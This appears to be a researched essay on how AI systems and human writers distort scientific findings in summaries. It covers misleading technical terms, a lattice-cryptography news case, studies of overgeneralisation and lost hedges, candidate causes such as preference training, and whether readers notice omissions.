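An AI system can faithfully repeat a misleading term. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) uses "glosslighting" to mean giving a familiar word a narrow technical definition while still benefiting from its usual associations. If someone objects to those associations, the speaker can fall back on the technical definition.

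Much of the evidence on this question comes from AI research itself. The paper that popularised "chain of thought", a method in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was actually "reasoning", but its title stated that the method "elicits reasoning". Researchers have defined "introspection" as a model's ability to report a fact about itself that a stronger model can't work out from the first model's training data, while most people take the word to mean looking into one's own mind. "Alignment" suggests harmony between a system and human values, but developers often measure it by how well a model satisfies a set of recorded preferences.

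LaCroix and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary ambiguity, which exists in every language and is usually harmless. Their concern is that the misleading impression is foreseeable and benefits the speaker, though they don't claim that researchers intend to deceive. Their paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often readers take these words in their familiar sense.

A faithful summary repeats a paper's misleading terms, just as it repeats its spin. A legislator who reads that a new model "is aligned" may assume much more than the developers tested. Replacing the term with a plainer description can also mislead. A legislator who hears only that a system "generates intermediate text" might conclude that it can't solve hard problems, although such systems now produce original mathematics. The safest approach is to leave out the disputed term and describe both what the researchers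 measured and what the system can do.

### Explaining a cryptographic attack to an official

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), an internal Claude model found the results. This is some evidence against the view that a machine needs socialising before it can master a field, although finding an algorithm doesn't show that a model can explain it to an outsider.

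Two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rely on lattices: ML-KEM, for creating encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. NIST intends both to withstand future quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed what the papers mean for these standards. The documented misreadings are by people, and nobody appears to have documented an AI system mistranslating the results, so the case only illustrates how a shift in meaning could happen.

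To a cryptographer, an "attack" is any method of defeating a scheme, even if no computer could ever run it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack on the standards needs "vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks", which were already far from feasible. An official who reads that an AI has found an attack on government encryption standards will probably think someone can now read the government's messages.

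Even specialists use "break" in two senses. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that certain very large structured lattices are now "easier to break" than unstructured ones of similar size, but that the results "do not break" lattice cryptography. The first statement compares how much work two mathematical problems would take, while the second is about whether anyone can defeat a system in use. A summary that kept only the first would quote an expert accurately but give the wrong impression.

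"Quasi-polynomial", which has no everyday meaning, describes how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. If n is the size of the problem, polynomial work grows like n raised to a fixed power, such as n³, and exponential work grows like 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial work grows at a rate between these two, because the power rises slowly with n.

| Size n | Polynomial, n³ | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log₂ n) | Exponential, 2ⁿ |
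|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

Cryptographers want attacks on their schemes to take exponential or nearly exponential work, so a quasi-polynomial attack is important news for them. But the label alone gives no idea of the cost of attacking a real system. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, and someone who looked up the definition might conclude from the table that an attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps, which is within reach of large organisations with ordinary computers. The actual running time, leaving out some smaller factors, is

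n^(poly(k) · log n),

where k is the number of structured components in the lattice and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. That extra term and the constants hidden in the notation make an enormous difference. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the smallest versions of the standards.

The advantage of the new method appears as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the computation required also rises exponentially with a polynomial in k. The result's importance for encryption may therefore depend on whether someone can improve that part of the method.

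CIRG also calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Computer scientists use this word for methods that need so much computation that nobody could use them. A model that repeated the word without this context could easily alarm an official by describing an attack on a galactic scale, when the word is reassuring in the original assessment.

Journalists had to describe the finding in ordinary words. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) says in its summary line that the research "weakens the math behind two encryption standards only slightly". "Slightly" gives the right practical impression but doesn't match either part of CIRG's assessment. Against the current standards, the new attack is worse than the old ones, so the standards are no easier to break. In theory, the change is large, because increasing n would add much less security than cryptographers had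 believed. The Reuters report that Tsai quotes kept the two parts separate, saying that the finding had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the standards but posed no practical threat.

CNBC's wording was riskier. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*, it used the word "crack" and covered the papers together with a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Rumours followed that no encryption was safe. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in the warning, issued on 2 December, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI later said that those discoveries were separate from the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Someone who knows only that both stories are about "encryption" would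 naturally combine them.

The confusion matters most to an official deciding whether an agency should continue moving to the new standards, who might think it prudent to wait after hearing that an AI has found an attack on them. CIRG recommends continuing, because waiting would leave the agency dependent on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move. Ryan's advice to "do nothing" was for people who already use the new standards and might rush to replace them, so it does not contradict these recommendations.

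A cryptographer needs to know that the attack is quantum, that it applies to module lattices of small rank, and how the computation it requires depends on n and k. An explanation for the official can leave out the terms "attack", "break" and "quasi-polynomial". It could say that researchers have found a new method that might one day weaken the new encryption, that using it today would take far more computation than methods already considered impossible, and that experts expect it to improve. It should add that the agency ought to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level its systems can support, and make sure it can replace the encryption quickly if the advice changes.

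## Do AI systems distort findings more than human intermediaries do?

People exaggerated scientific findings long before language models began to summarise them. Two studies tested human and AI retellings for distortion in the same way and found more distortion in the AI versions. But one study compared the models with medical experts, and the other compared them with journalists who were doing a different job. Neither shows whether a chatbot is worse than the press release or news story that most people would otherwise rely on.

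### Press releases and the news that follows

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They checked whether the press releases and news stories went further than the papers in three ways: giving more direct advice, making a correlation sound more like a cause, and applying research on animals or cells to people. They ranked causal claims on a seven-point scale. Saying that wine "might increase" the risk of cancer ranks above saying that it "is associated with" cancer and below saying that it "increases" the risk.

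| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it (%) | News with it, if the release had it (%) | News with it, if the release did not (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40 | 58 | 17 | 6.5 |
| Cause from correlation | 33 | 81 | 18 | 20 |
| Animals or cells to humans | 36 | 86 | 10 | 56 |

In the first column, the 40% for exaggerated advice covers only the 213 cases where the paper, press release or news gave any advice, though the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the releases. The 85 releases with exaggerated advice are 18% of all 462. The other two percentages also cover only the relevant kinds of study.

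The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When a press release overstated a cause, 81% of the news stories did too, so the odds were 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3. When the release did not, the odds were 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. The odds ratio is therefore about 20, even though 81% is four and a half times 18%. For common events, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the percentages.

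Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases, which universities rarely issue without the scientists' approval. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some papers may be easy for anyone to exaggerate. Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Of the releases that overstated a causal claim, 57% made the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

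In October 2026, the University of California, Berkeley announced that using AI for ten minutes "erodes your ability to persist at hard things". Cutts (2026) explains in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* that participants in the study had AI help with fractions and reading questions for ten minutes, then lost it. These participants gave up sooner than people who had never had the help, on a task where wrong answers had no consequences. One of the study's authors disowned the press's wording. The biologist Carl Bergstrom replied that scientists can check their own university's press releases and have a duty to do so.

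Press offices may have improved since 2011. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that releases overstated causal claims less often after researchers had drawn attention to the problem.

### Findings in news stories and tweets

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) examines 800 pairs of sentences, each made up of a finding from a paper and a report of it in a news story or tweet. Crowdworkers with a degree in the paper's field or a related one labelled the sentences. The causal relation differed in 54% of pairs and the level of certainty in 60%, and the report was more general than the paper in 49%.

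These totals include changes that made claims weaker. Only 14.2% of news reports and 12.4% of tweets presented something as a cause when the paper had found a correlation or no relation. News reports were more general than the paper in 42.5% of pairs and more specific in 28.5%. Tweets were more general in 67.4% and more specific in 16.5%.

The labels were also noisy, with agreement between annotators (kappa) of only about 0.2. Annotators rated the certainty of each sentence separately, so two equally certain sentences could easily get different ratings. Wührl and colleagues also excluded pairs in which the report almost copied the paper, which removed some of the most faithful reporting.

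### Models compared with science journalists

Belem and colleagues used news sentences from the same collection but got a much lower figure. Their judge compared the two sentences in each pair directly and found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human-written pairs. Since the human rate depends so much on the method, a model's score is informative only when compared with a human score from the same judge.

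By this judge's standard, the five main models changed how certain the findings sounded in 44.3% to 75.3% of their news rewrites. Among the larger versions tested, GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, 39.5%, when judging its own rewrites.

Belem and colleagues say this was not a controlled comparison. The models rewrote single sentences, while the human writers wrote whole stories, possibly with other information and different editorial aims. The human sentences, unlike the models', had also been filtered. Belem and colleagues kept only pairs that earlier annotators had scored at least 4 out of 5 for describing the same finding, so the count excluded the journalists' loosest retellings.

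The human figure also includes both increases and decreases in certainty. The full GPT-5.4 mostly lowered certainty, and raised it in only 15.1% of its rewrites. If more than about 63% of the journalists' changes were increases, the journalists overstated certainty more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### Models compared with medical experts

*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes summaries of new medical research, written by experts for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee compared its summaries of 100 medical articles with 600 summaries of the same articles by OpenAI's models and DeepSeek. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

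The paper's abstract describes the model summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, which confuses odds with probability. If 30% of the expert summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 68% of the model summaries did, a little over twice the share. If the expert figure were 10%, the model figure would be 35%.

The models also differed widely, which the combined figure does not show. Converting the paper's regression coefficients gives an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly, a result that narrowly missed the study's cut-off for significance. The odds ratio was between 3.2 and 6.5 in three separate runs of the same model inside ChatGPT, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude, whose summaries had stayed closest to the original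 abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee point out that other human writers might do worse than these experts, since university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to hype results. Any publication that habitually reports results in the past tense would also do well on their measure.

### When people prefer the AI version

Some studies favour the models. Peters and Chin-Yee cite Van Veen and colleagues (2024), who reported that summaries of clinical texts by specially adapted models were "preferable to human summaries in terms of completeness and correctness". This is evidence about fidelity as well as preference, but it comes from clinical texts rather than research papers.

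Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, ran a randomised trial with 18 Cochrane reviews that already had plain-language summaries by their authors. ChatGPT-4o wrote a new summary from each review's abstract. Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group then assessed summaries without knowing who had written them. They considered the model's version good enough to submit in 64% of assessments, compared with 36% for the human version. The median readability score was 10 out of 10 for the model's summaries and 8 for the human ones.

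The two editorial members also checked the summaries against Cochrane's guidelines. They judged that ChatGPT-4o described the limitations of the evidence adequately in 64% of assessments, and the human authors in 36%. So a model can report limitations more often than experts do, at least with a careful prompt. The researchers based their prompt on Cochrane's guidelines and revised it after early versions led ChatGPT to invent content, leave things out or change the meaning. The researchers don't know whether the human authors followed the same guidelines.

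The two editorial members co-wrote the study. Their checklist had no separate item for accuracy, so a well-organised summary that slightly overstated a result could still have received full marks.

Mondal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did assess accuracy in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Model Chatbots*. They took 30 plain-language summaries published before ChatGPT's release and had six chatbots write new ones from the same abstracts. Three of the researchers scored all 210 summaries out of 10 for seven qualities, with the writers' names removed. The table also gives reading level as the US school grade needed to understand the text.

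| Writer | Reading level (grade) | Accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 15.1 | 9.40 | 8.89 |
| Perplexity | 12.9 | 9.12 | 8.80 |
| Copilot | 11.1 | 8.91 | 8.69 |
| Meta AI | 11.0 | 9.13 | 8.98 |
| ChatGPT | 10.9 | 8.96 | 8.80 |
| Claude | 9.7 | 8.97 | 8.89 |
| Gemini | 7.4 | 8.22 | 8.56 |

All six chatbots scored significantly lower than the human authors on accuracy, though none differed significantly from them in overall score. The overall score averages accuracy with qualities such as active voice and inclusive language, so it hides the difference that matters most here. Gemini's summaries were the easiest to read, the least accurate and the shortest, averaging 95 words compared with 147 for the human versions. For the other five chatbots, the gap in accuracy was less than half a point, which may be too small to affect a reader's decisions.

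Liu and colleagues argue that people who pick a favourite summary may be rewarding fluent writing rather than content. Even so, their raters ranked the human summary above any given model's for overall quality 66% to 90% of the time. The human lead in faithfulness and informativeness grew with freshly written summaries, which the models could not have seen in training.

Other comparisons provide little evidence about distortion because they measure other outcomes. In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) assessed the readability and linguistic features of rewritten cancer summaries. In *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025) measured readability and the time and effort medical writers saved.

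Two papers in this field describe the findings of the same study differently. Mondal and colleagues cite a study by Ovelman and colleagues as showing that Claude 2 can write accurate plain-language summaries with minor errors. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues cite it as showing that the AI summaries were not accurate and comprehensive enough compared with human ones.

### ChatGPT at the *Science* press office

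SciPak, the press team for the journal *Science* and its sister journals, sends reporters a weekly newsletter about forthcoming papers. Staff writer Abigail Eisenstadt explained on the podcast Grammar Girl that it usually contains five news briefs of 250 to 350 words. In December 2023, the team began testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write briefs in the same style. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* quotes the team's conclusion that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

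*Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* reports that the team's writers scored the summaries on two questions, giving only one summary a 5 on either question and giving 30 scores of 1. They complained that ChatGPT often confused correlation with causation and left out context, such as the fact that soft actuators, the flexible parts that move some robots, tend to be very slow. It also overused words like "groundbreaking", but stopped when the prompt addressed this. It usually restated straightforward papers well, but was weaker at explaining methods, limitations and wider implications.

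The trial tested whether ChatGPT could match a house style, so a low score did not necessarily mean that a summary was inaccurate. In a report quoted in a blog post about the trial, the team wrote that the findings apply only to ChatGPT Plus and SciPak's standards, and that the assessment could not account for human biases. The writers were judging a tool that could take over part of their job. In the Cochrane trial, by contrast, assessors did not know who had written each summary, and correctly identified ChatGPT's work only 20% of the time.

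### The best writer, a typical writer or no explanation

An organisation that already employs expert writers, such as *Science* or *NEJM Journal Watch*, should compare a model with those writers. The models tested so far mostly did worse than expert writers. The Cochrane result is the main exception, although the people who write Cochrane's summaries are experts in medical research and not necessarily in writing for the public.

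Someone who would otherwise learn about a study from a headline needs to know how a model compares with a typical press release or news story. These studies can't show this, partly because they count different kinds of distortion. For example, claims that turned a correlation into a cause were central to the press release study, but Peters and Chin-Yee had no category for them.

A fair test would be quite easy to run, because Sumner and colleagues published their coding sheets and instructions. Researchers could have current models summarise the same papers and code the summaries in the same way. A model that overstated causation in fewer than 33% of its summaries of correlational studies would do better than the press offices did in 2011. The researchers would have to keep the original press releases out of the model's search results. Ideally, they would also add recent papers, because the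 model may have seen the old releases in training.

For many patients, the alternative to an AI summary is a technical document they can't follow. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients each compared a radiology report with an AI summary of it. On average, they rated the summary 1.19 points easier to understand for simple cases and 1.60 points easier for complex ones. These ratings measure how easy the texts seemed to understand, so they don't show whether patients understood the findings correctly.

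*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomised trials with neurosurgery patients. Patients would receive an AI translation of their medical documents, checked for medical accuracy, before seeing the doctor. The trials would measure whether this improves communication in the consultation.

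A summary that is less accurate than an expert's could still help a patient who would otherwise understand nothing. It could also do harm if it replaces a conversation with the doctor, because a patient who might have asked about a confusing report may see no need to ask after reading a clear but slightly wrong summary.

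## Why do language models drop qualifications?

Nobody has established why language models drop qualifications, and the right fix depends on the cause. If qualifications are lost because summaries are short, asking for a longer one should help. If training has steered models away from hedges because people dislike them, users can do little and developers would have to change the training. Models may also copy the style of science news or strengthen claims that fit their training data, and the papers themselves may overstate their findings. Several of these causes could operate at once.

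### Shortening

LLaMA shortened the conclusion of the dulaglutide trial from 43 words to 18, but the length limit didn't force it to drop the comparison with placebo or the 26-week period. A 16-word sentence can keep both: "Over 26 weeks, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes." LLaMA also changed "was" to "is", which saves no words.

Belem and colleagues tested how much length matters to certainty when models rewrite single sentences. They used a regression to predict increases in certainty from the change in length, controlling for which model wrote the sentence and how close it stayed to the original meaning. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the original (β = −0.96 for length). Rewriting a finding as news also made an increase in certainty more likely, even after adjusting for length and the other factors (β = 0.74).

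For several models, about 45% to 55% of the news rewrites that stayed within one word of the original length still sounded more certain. A model can add certainty without changing the word count, for example by replacing "suggests" with "shows".

Shortening is therefore a cause, but not the only one. It probably matters more for whole papers than for single sentences. In the machine-learning papers that Jang and colleagues collected, the full text averages about 12,000 words and the authors' own one-line summary averages 20. But the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* condensed full articles without generalising significantly more than the articles did.

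### The style of science news

Science journalists often leave out hedges, and a model that has read a lot of science news may do the same when asked to write it. If so, news rewrites should gain certainty more often than paraphrases. This matches the results of Belem and colleagues, in which certainty rose in 39.7% of news rewrites and 26.7% of paraphrases, averaged over the five main models tested. The news versions stayed about as close to the original meaning as the paraphrases did, so the difference wasn't simply due to their straying further from the original.

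The figure for paraphrases is a problem for this explanation. Nobody asked the models for a news style, and academic writing has a strong convention of hedging, yet increases in certainty were still two thirds as common as in the news task. Radiology reports also have conventions for expressing degrees of doubt. A model that followed them should have kept "could represent", but certainty kept rising as models repeatedly paraphrased those sentences.

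The wording of the request may matter as much as the genre. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which two models were asked to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". In all 45 cases, the revision removed hedges or added unsupported numbers or promotional comparisons. GPT-4o mini alone added 54 superlatives. However, the test used invented paragraphs, and asking for "compelling" prose comes close to asking for exaggeration.

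Liao and colleagues gave models three different requests, all for text intended for a leading conference. Asking models to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced many more unsupported qualifications than asking them to maximise the chance of acceptance. Asking them to polish the text produced almost none, as before. A model that only imitated the style of conference papers should have responded similarly to all three requests.

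### Training on human preferences

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then train it on preferences. In the best-known version of this last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. A common form of the prediction is

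P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose raters choose a plain sentence over a hedged one 55% of the time. A reward model can match this rate by scoring the plain sentence only 0.2 higher. But the language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, and without a constraint it would learn to write the plain sentence every time. Developers normally limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Even so, raters' slight dislike of hedges could lead the model to drop them routinely.

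Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this effect in models from 2023. When asked to answer questions and state how certain they were, base models and a model fine-tuned only on examples used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty. In models trained with RLHF, expressions of certainty were more common.

Zhou and colleagues also examined a public reward model and the human ratings used to train it. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. By the formula above, a gap as large as the one between plain and uncertain wording would mean that raters choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. In the actual ratings, they chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model test used openings such as "I think it's" with no answer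 after them, which may have exaggerated the gap.

The raters slightly preferred plain text to text with emphatic words like "certainly". This matches what often happens in rewriting, where a model can make a claim sound firmer by deleting "may", without adding "definitely".

Later reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had examined and some of the best then available. They compared direct answers with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

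*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, so training on raters' choices could reward confidence even when it is misplaced.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models also favour vague answers more than people do. A vague claim can still sound confident. "Dulaglutide is effective" is vaguer than "dulaglutide was superior to placebo through 26 weeks", but it also sounds firmer. A reward model that favoured both plain and vague wording would push a summary towards sentences like the first.

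All this evidence concerns how models answer questions or how reward models score answers. Belem and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish why models change the level of certainty when they rewrite text. When a model rewrites a text, the source already gives the right level of certainty, so the model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge as it does when answering a question.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training may also be a cause, because it may teach models to give answers that seem useful to as many people as possible, and because fine-tuning may disrupt skills a model had already learned. As support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because one can't tell from the label "preview" how much preference training a model has had. The Claude models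 also stayed closest to the abstracts, even though Anthropic trains them on preferences too.

### When caution scores higher

Recent GPT models add unsupported qualifications when revising papers, which suggests that preference training doesn't always reward confidence. Liao and colleagues can't tell which part of training causes this, but they found that AI reviewers give higher scores to text with these qualifications. They had a model remove only the added qualifications from 144 rewritten paragraphs, then had two other models review both versions. Without the qualifications, scores for soundness fell by an average of 1.12 points out of 10. Some of the fall may reflect lost content, since scores fell further when the model removed more words.

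Four human readers, all PhD students, reacted differently, rating GPT-6 Astra's more qualified paragraphs 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for versions it had only polished. If these reactions are typical, training on human ratings could discourage qualifications, while training on AI reviews could encourage them. The two kinds of feedback may also concern different kinds of caution, since saying "I'm not sure" before a simple answer suggests ignorance, while stating a limit on a research claim suggests care.

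How preference training affects a model's confidence depends on which answers the raters or reward models rate highly, so the claim that it makes models overconfident is too broad. Developers of current commercial models rarely publish enough about these ratings for others to check their effect.

### What the model already accepts

A model might strengthen a finding because the finding agrees with what the model has already learned. If so, it would turn "coffee may be harmless" into "coffee is harmless" when it already rated the claim as true, and add doubt when it rated it as false. This could also explain why certainty changed less often in radiology, where a model can't have prior knowledge of a particular patient's lungs.

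Belem and colleagues tested this explanation by asking models whether they supported or opposed each scientific finding, and how strongly. They compared the answers with the change in certainty when the models rewrote the findings. The explanation predicts a clear positive correlation, but the correlation was about −0.1 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship).

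The test is evidence against prior belief as a main cause of changes in certainty, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The measure of certainty is noisy, which makes a correlation look weaker than it is. A model may also reproduce a familiar phrase whether or not it would endorse the claim when asked.

The test also did not cover how broadly a claim applies. DeepSeek tends to cite established knowledge to justify generic claims, which suggests that background knowledge could still play a part in overgeneralisation.

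### Papers that overstate their own findings

Copyright and paywalls often prevent a model from accessing full papers, so it may have only the abstract. An agent that cites pages without opening them has even less information. If an abstract states results too strongly, a model could overstate the evidence by repeating the abstract accurately.

In six of the eight journals that Thelwall studied, GPT-OSS 120B rated the main claim weakest in the discussion. The average rating was highest in the abstract for some journals, including those in healthcare and chemistry, and in the conclusions for others. The humanities journal was one of the two exceptions, but only 16% of its articles had all three sections needed for inclusion.

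Thelwall didn't check the ratings against human ones, reasoning that a model's reading of the claim is what matters. But GPT-OSS was given the full article when it rated the abstract, so the study doesn't show that a model given only the abstract would write a more confident answer than one given the full text.

Peters and Chin-Yee's results suggest that access to the full text isn't enough to stop language models from dropping qualifications. The table gives odds ratios for a generalised conclusion, calculated from their regression coefficients, with the original texts as the baseline.

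| Model | Summaries of abstracts | Summaries of full articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 9.0 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 3.2 | 41 |

All three ratios were higher for full articles, when they should have been lower if the lack of full text were the main problem. The two columns come from different texts and separate statistical models, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

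Overstatement in a source can explain exaggeration that a summary repeats, such as the spin that Yun and colleagues found in plain-language summaries, but it can't explain why a summary goes further than its source.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The best-supported causes of the changes that models themselves introduce are shortening the text and the wording of the request. Preference training is also a plausible cause, but nobody appears to have tested its effect on rewriting. The models needed for such a test are public. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the developers of Tulu 3 8B and two OLMo models have released a version from each stage of training: base, fine-tuned, preference-trained and final.

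Two studies have compared models before and after later training on related questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that high-confidence errors in the Tulu 3 family rose from 63 in the base model to 621 after later training. Confidence here meant the probability a model assigned to its answer, not how certain the answer sounded. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found a difference in how models respond to confident and tentative questions, which was absent from every base model tested and present in every final one.

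The explanations predict different results, so researchers could test them by giving every version of a model the same findings to rewrite, including some invented ones that no model could have seen. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so each version would need the same few worked examples, with rewrites that neither add nor remove certainty.

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
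| Shortening | Increases in certainty mostly disappear when rewrites match the original length |
| Style learned from published text | The base model already raises certainty, especially in news |
| Preference training | Increases become much more common after the preference stage |
| Prior belief | Models strengthen findings they accept more often than invented ones |

A jump in dropped hedges at the preference stage would not show what caused it, because that stage changes many habits at once. To test the cause, researchers could train two copies of the fine-tuned model, one on ordinary preference data and one on data in which correctly hedged texts win as often as unhedged ones. If only the first copy began dropping hedges, the raters' choices would be the likely cause.

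The result might not apply to the leading commercial models. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that recent ones resist leading questions in a way that none of the open models do at any stage of training. This suggests that the commercial developers use a training step that the open models don't go through.

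## Can readers tell that something is missing?

A reader who has only the summary usually can't tell that a qualifier is missing, because an omission doesn't conflict with anything they already know, as a false statement might.

Readers can notice some gaps if they know what a study normally reports. Someone who knows that trials have a comparison group can ask what a treatment was compared with, how many people took part and for how long. This knowledge is less useful for noticing unusual limits. For example, one trial found that parachutes made no difference to people jumping from aircraft, but the aircraft were on the ground. Few readers would think to ask about that if a summary left it out.

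Readers may also take silence as good news, on the assumption that a summary would mention any serious problem. Suppose a share p of studies have a serious limitation, and the summariser mentions it with probability k and never invents one. When a summary mentions no limitation, the chance that the study has one anyway is

p(1 − k) / (p(1 − k) + 1 − p).

If half of all studies have a serious limitation, and an AI system mentions such limitations 90% of the time, then a summary that mentions none lowers the chance that the study has one from 50% to 9%. If the system mentions them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. Readers rarely know how often the system mentions limitations, and the summary could look exactly the same in both cases.

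Readers could find omissions by checking the source, but they often want a summary because the source is too long or too technical for them. An official who can't follow a paper can't search it for limits that the summary left out. Many people don't look at the source at all. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow. Having both texts doesn't guarantee that omissions will be found, since the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than chance at spotting them.

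### What readers take a bare claim to mean

When a summary leaves out how far a finding applies, readers have to judge that for themselves. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Chin-Yee and three colleagues used a survey to compare how 432 people and two language models make this judgement. The 192 laypeople had at most a bachelor's degree. The 240 experts had graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered the survey 50 times.

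The survey used 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading journals, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants saw each conclusion once, with six in each version. They used five-point scales to rate how broadly each conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

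Across all participants, readers rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points less broad than generics, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points less broad. They rated past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, but hedged ones less credible, by 0.14 points. The researchers suggest that scientists needn't fear that careful past-tense wording will make them less persuasive.

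The table shows how four of the groups rated generics compared with laypeople.

| Group | Breadth | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople read generics more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, but less broadly than both models. The researchers who ran the study had predicted that laypeople would read them most broadly.

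The experts also responded more to the wording than laypeople did. The paper's coefficients and group sizes imply that changing a generic to the past tense lowered the breadth rating by about a quarter of a point among laypeople, half a point among biomedical researchers and three quarters of a point among psychologists. The small gain in credibility also came mostly from the experts, since laypeople found the two versions about equally credible.

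Experts saw a bigger difference than lay readers did between a generic and a qualified claim. The researchers conclude that experts are more alert to overreach, since assuming that every generic has unstated limits should have made the difference smaller. When a model changes "was superior" to "is effective", an expert loses a cue that lay readers hardly use. The past tense may therefore do less to prevent lay readers from overgeneralising than its advocates hope.

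The researchers also argue that this alertness comes from knowing the particular field, because experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. The evidence for this is thin, since the study had only 20 scientists from other fields. Their breadth ratings for generics were 0.23 points below the laypeople's, not far from the psychologists' gap of 0.32. It is unclear whether a physicist would read a medical summary like a doctor or like a layperson.

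The laypeople were also unusually well educated. Of the 192, 179 had a bachelor's degree, and a quarter came from psychology or biomedicine. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people who have never studied at university read the same sentences.

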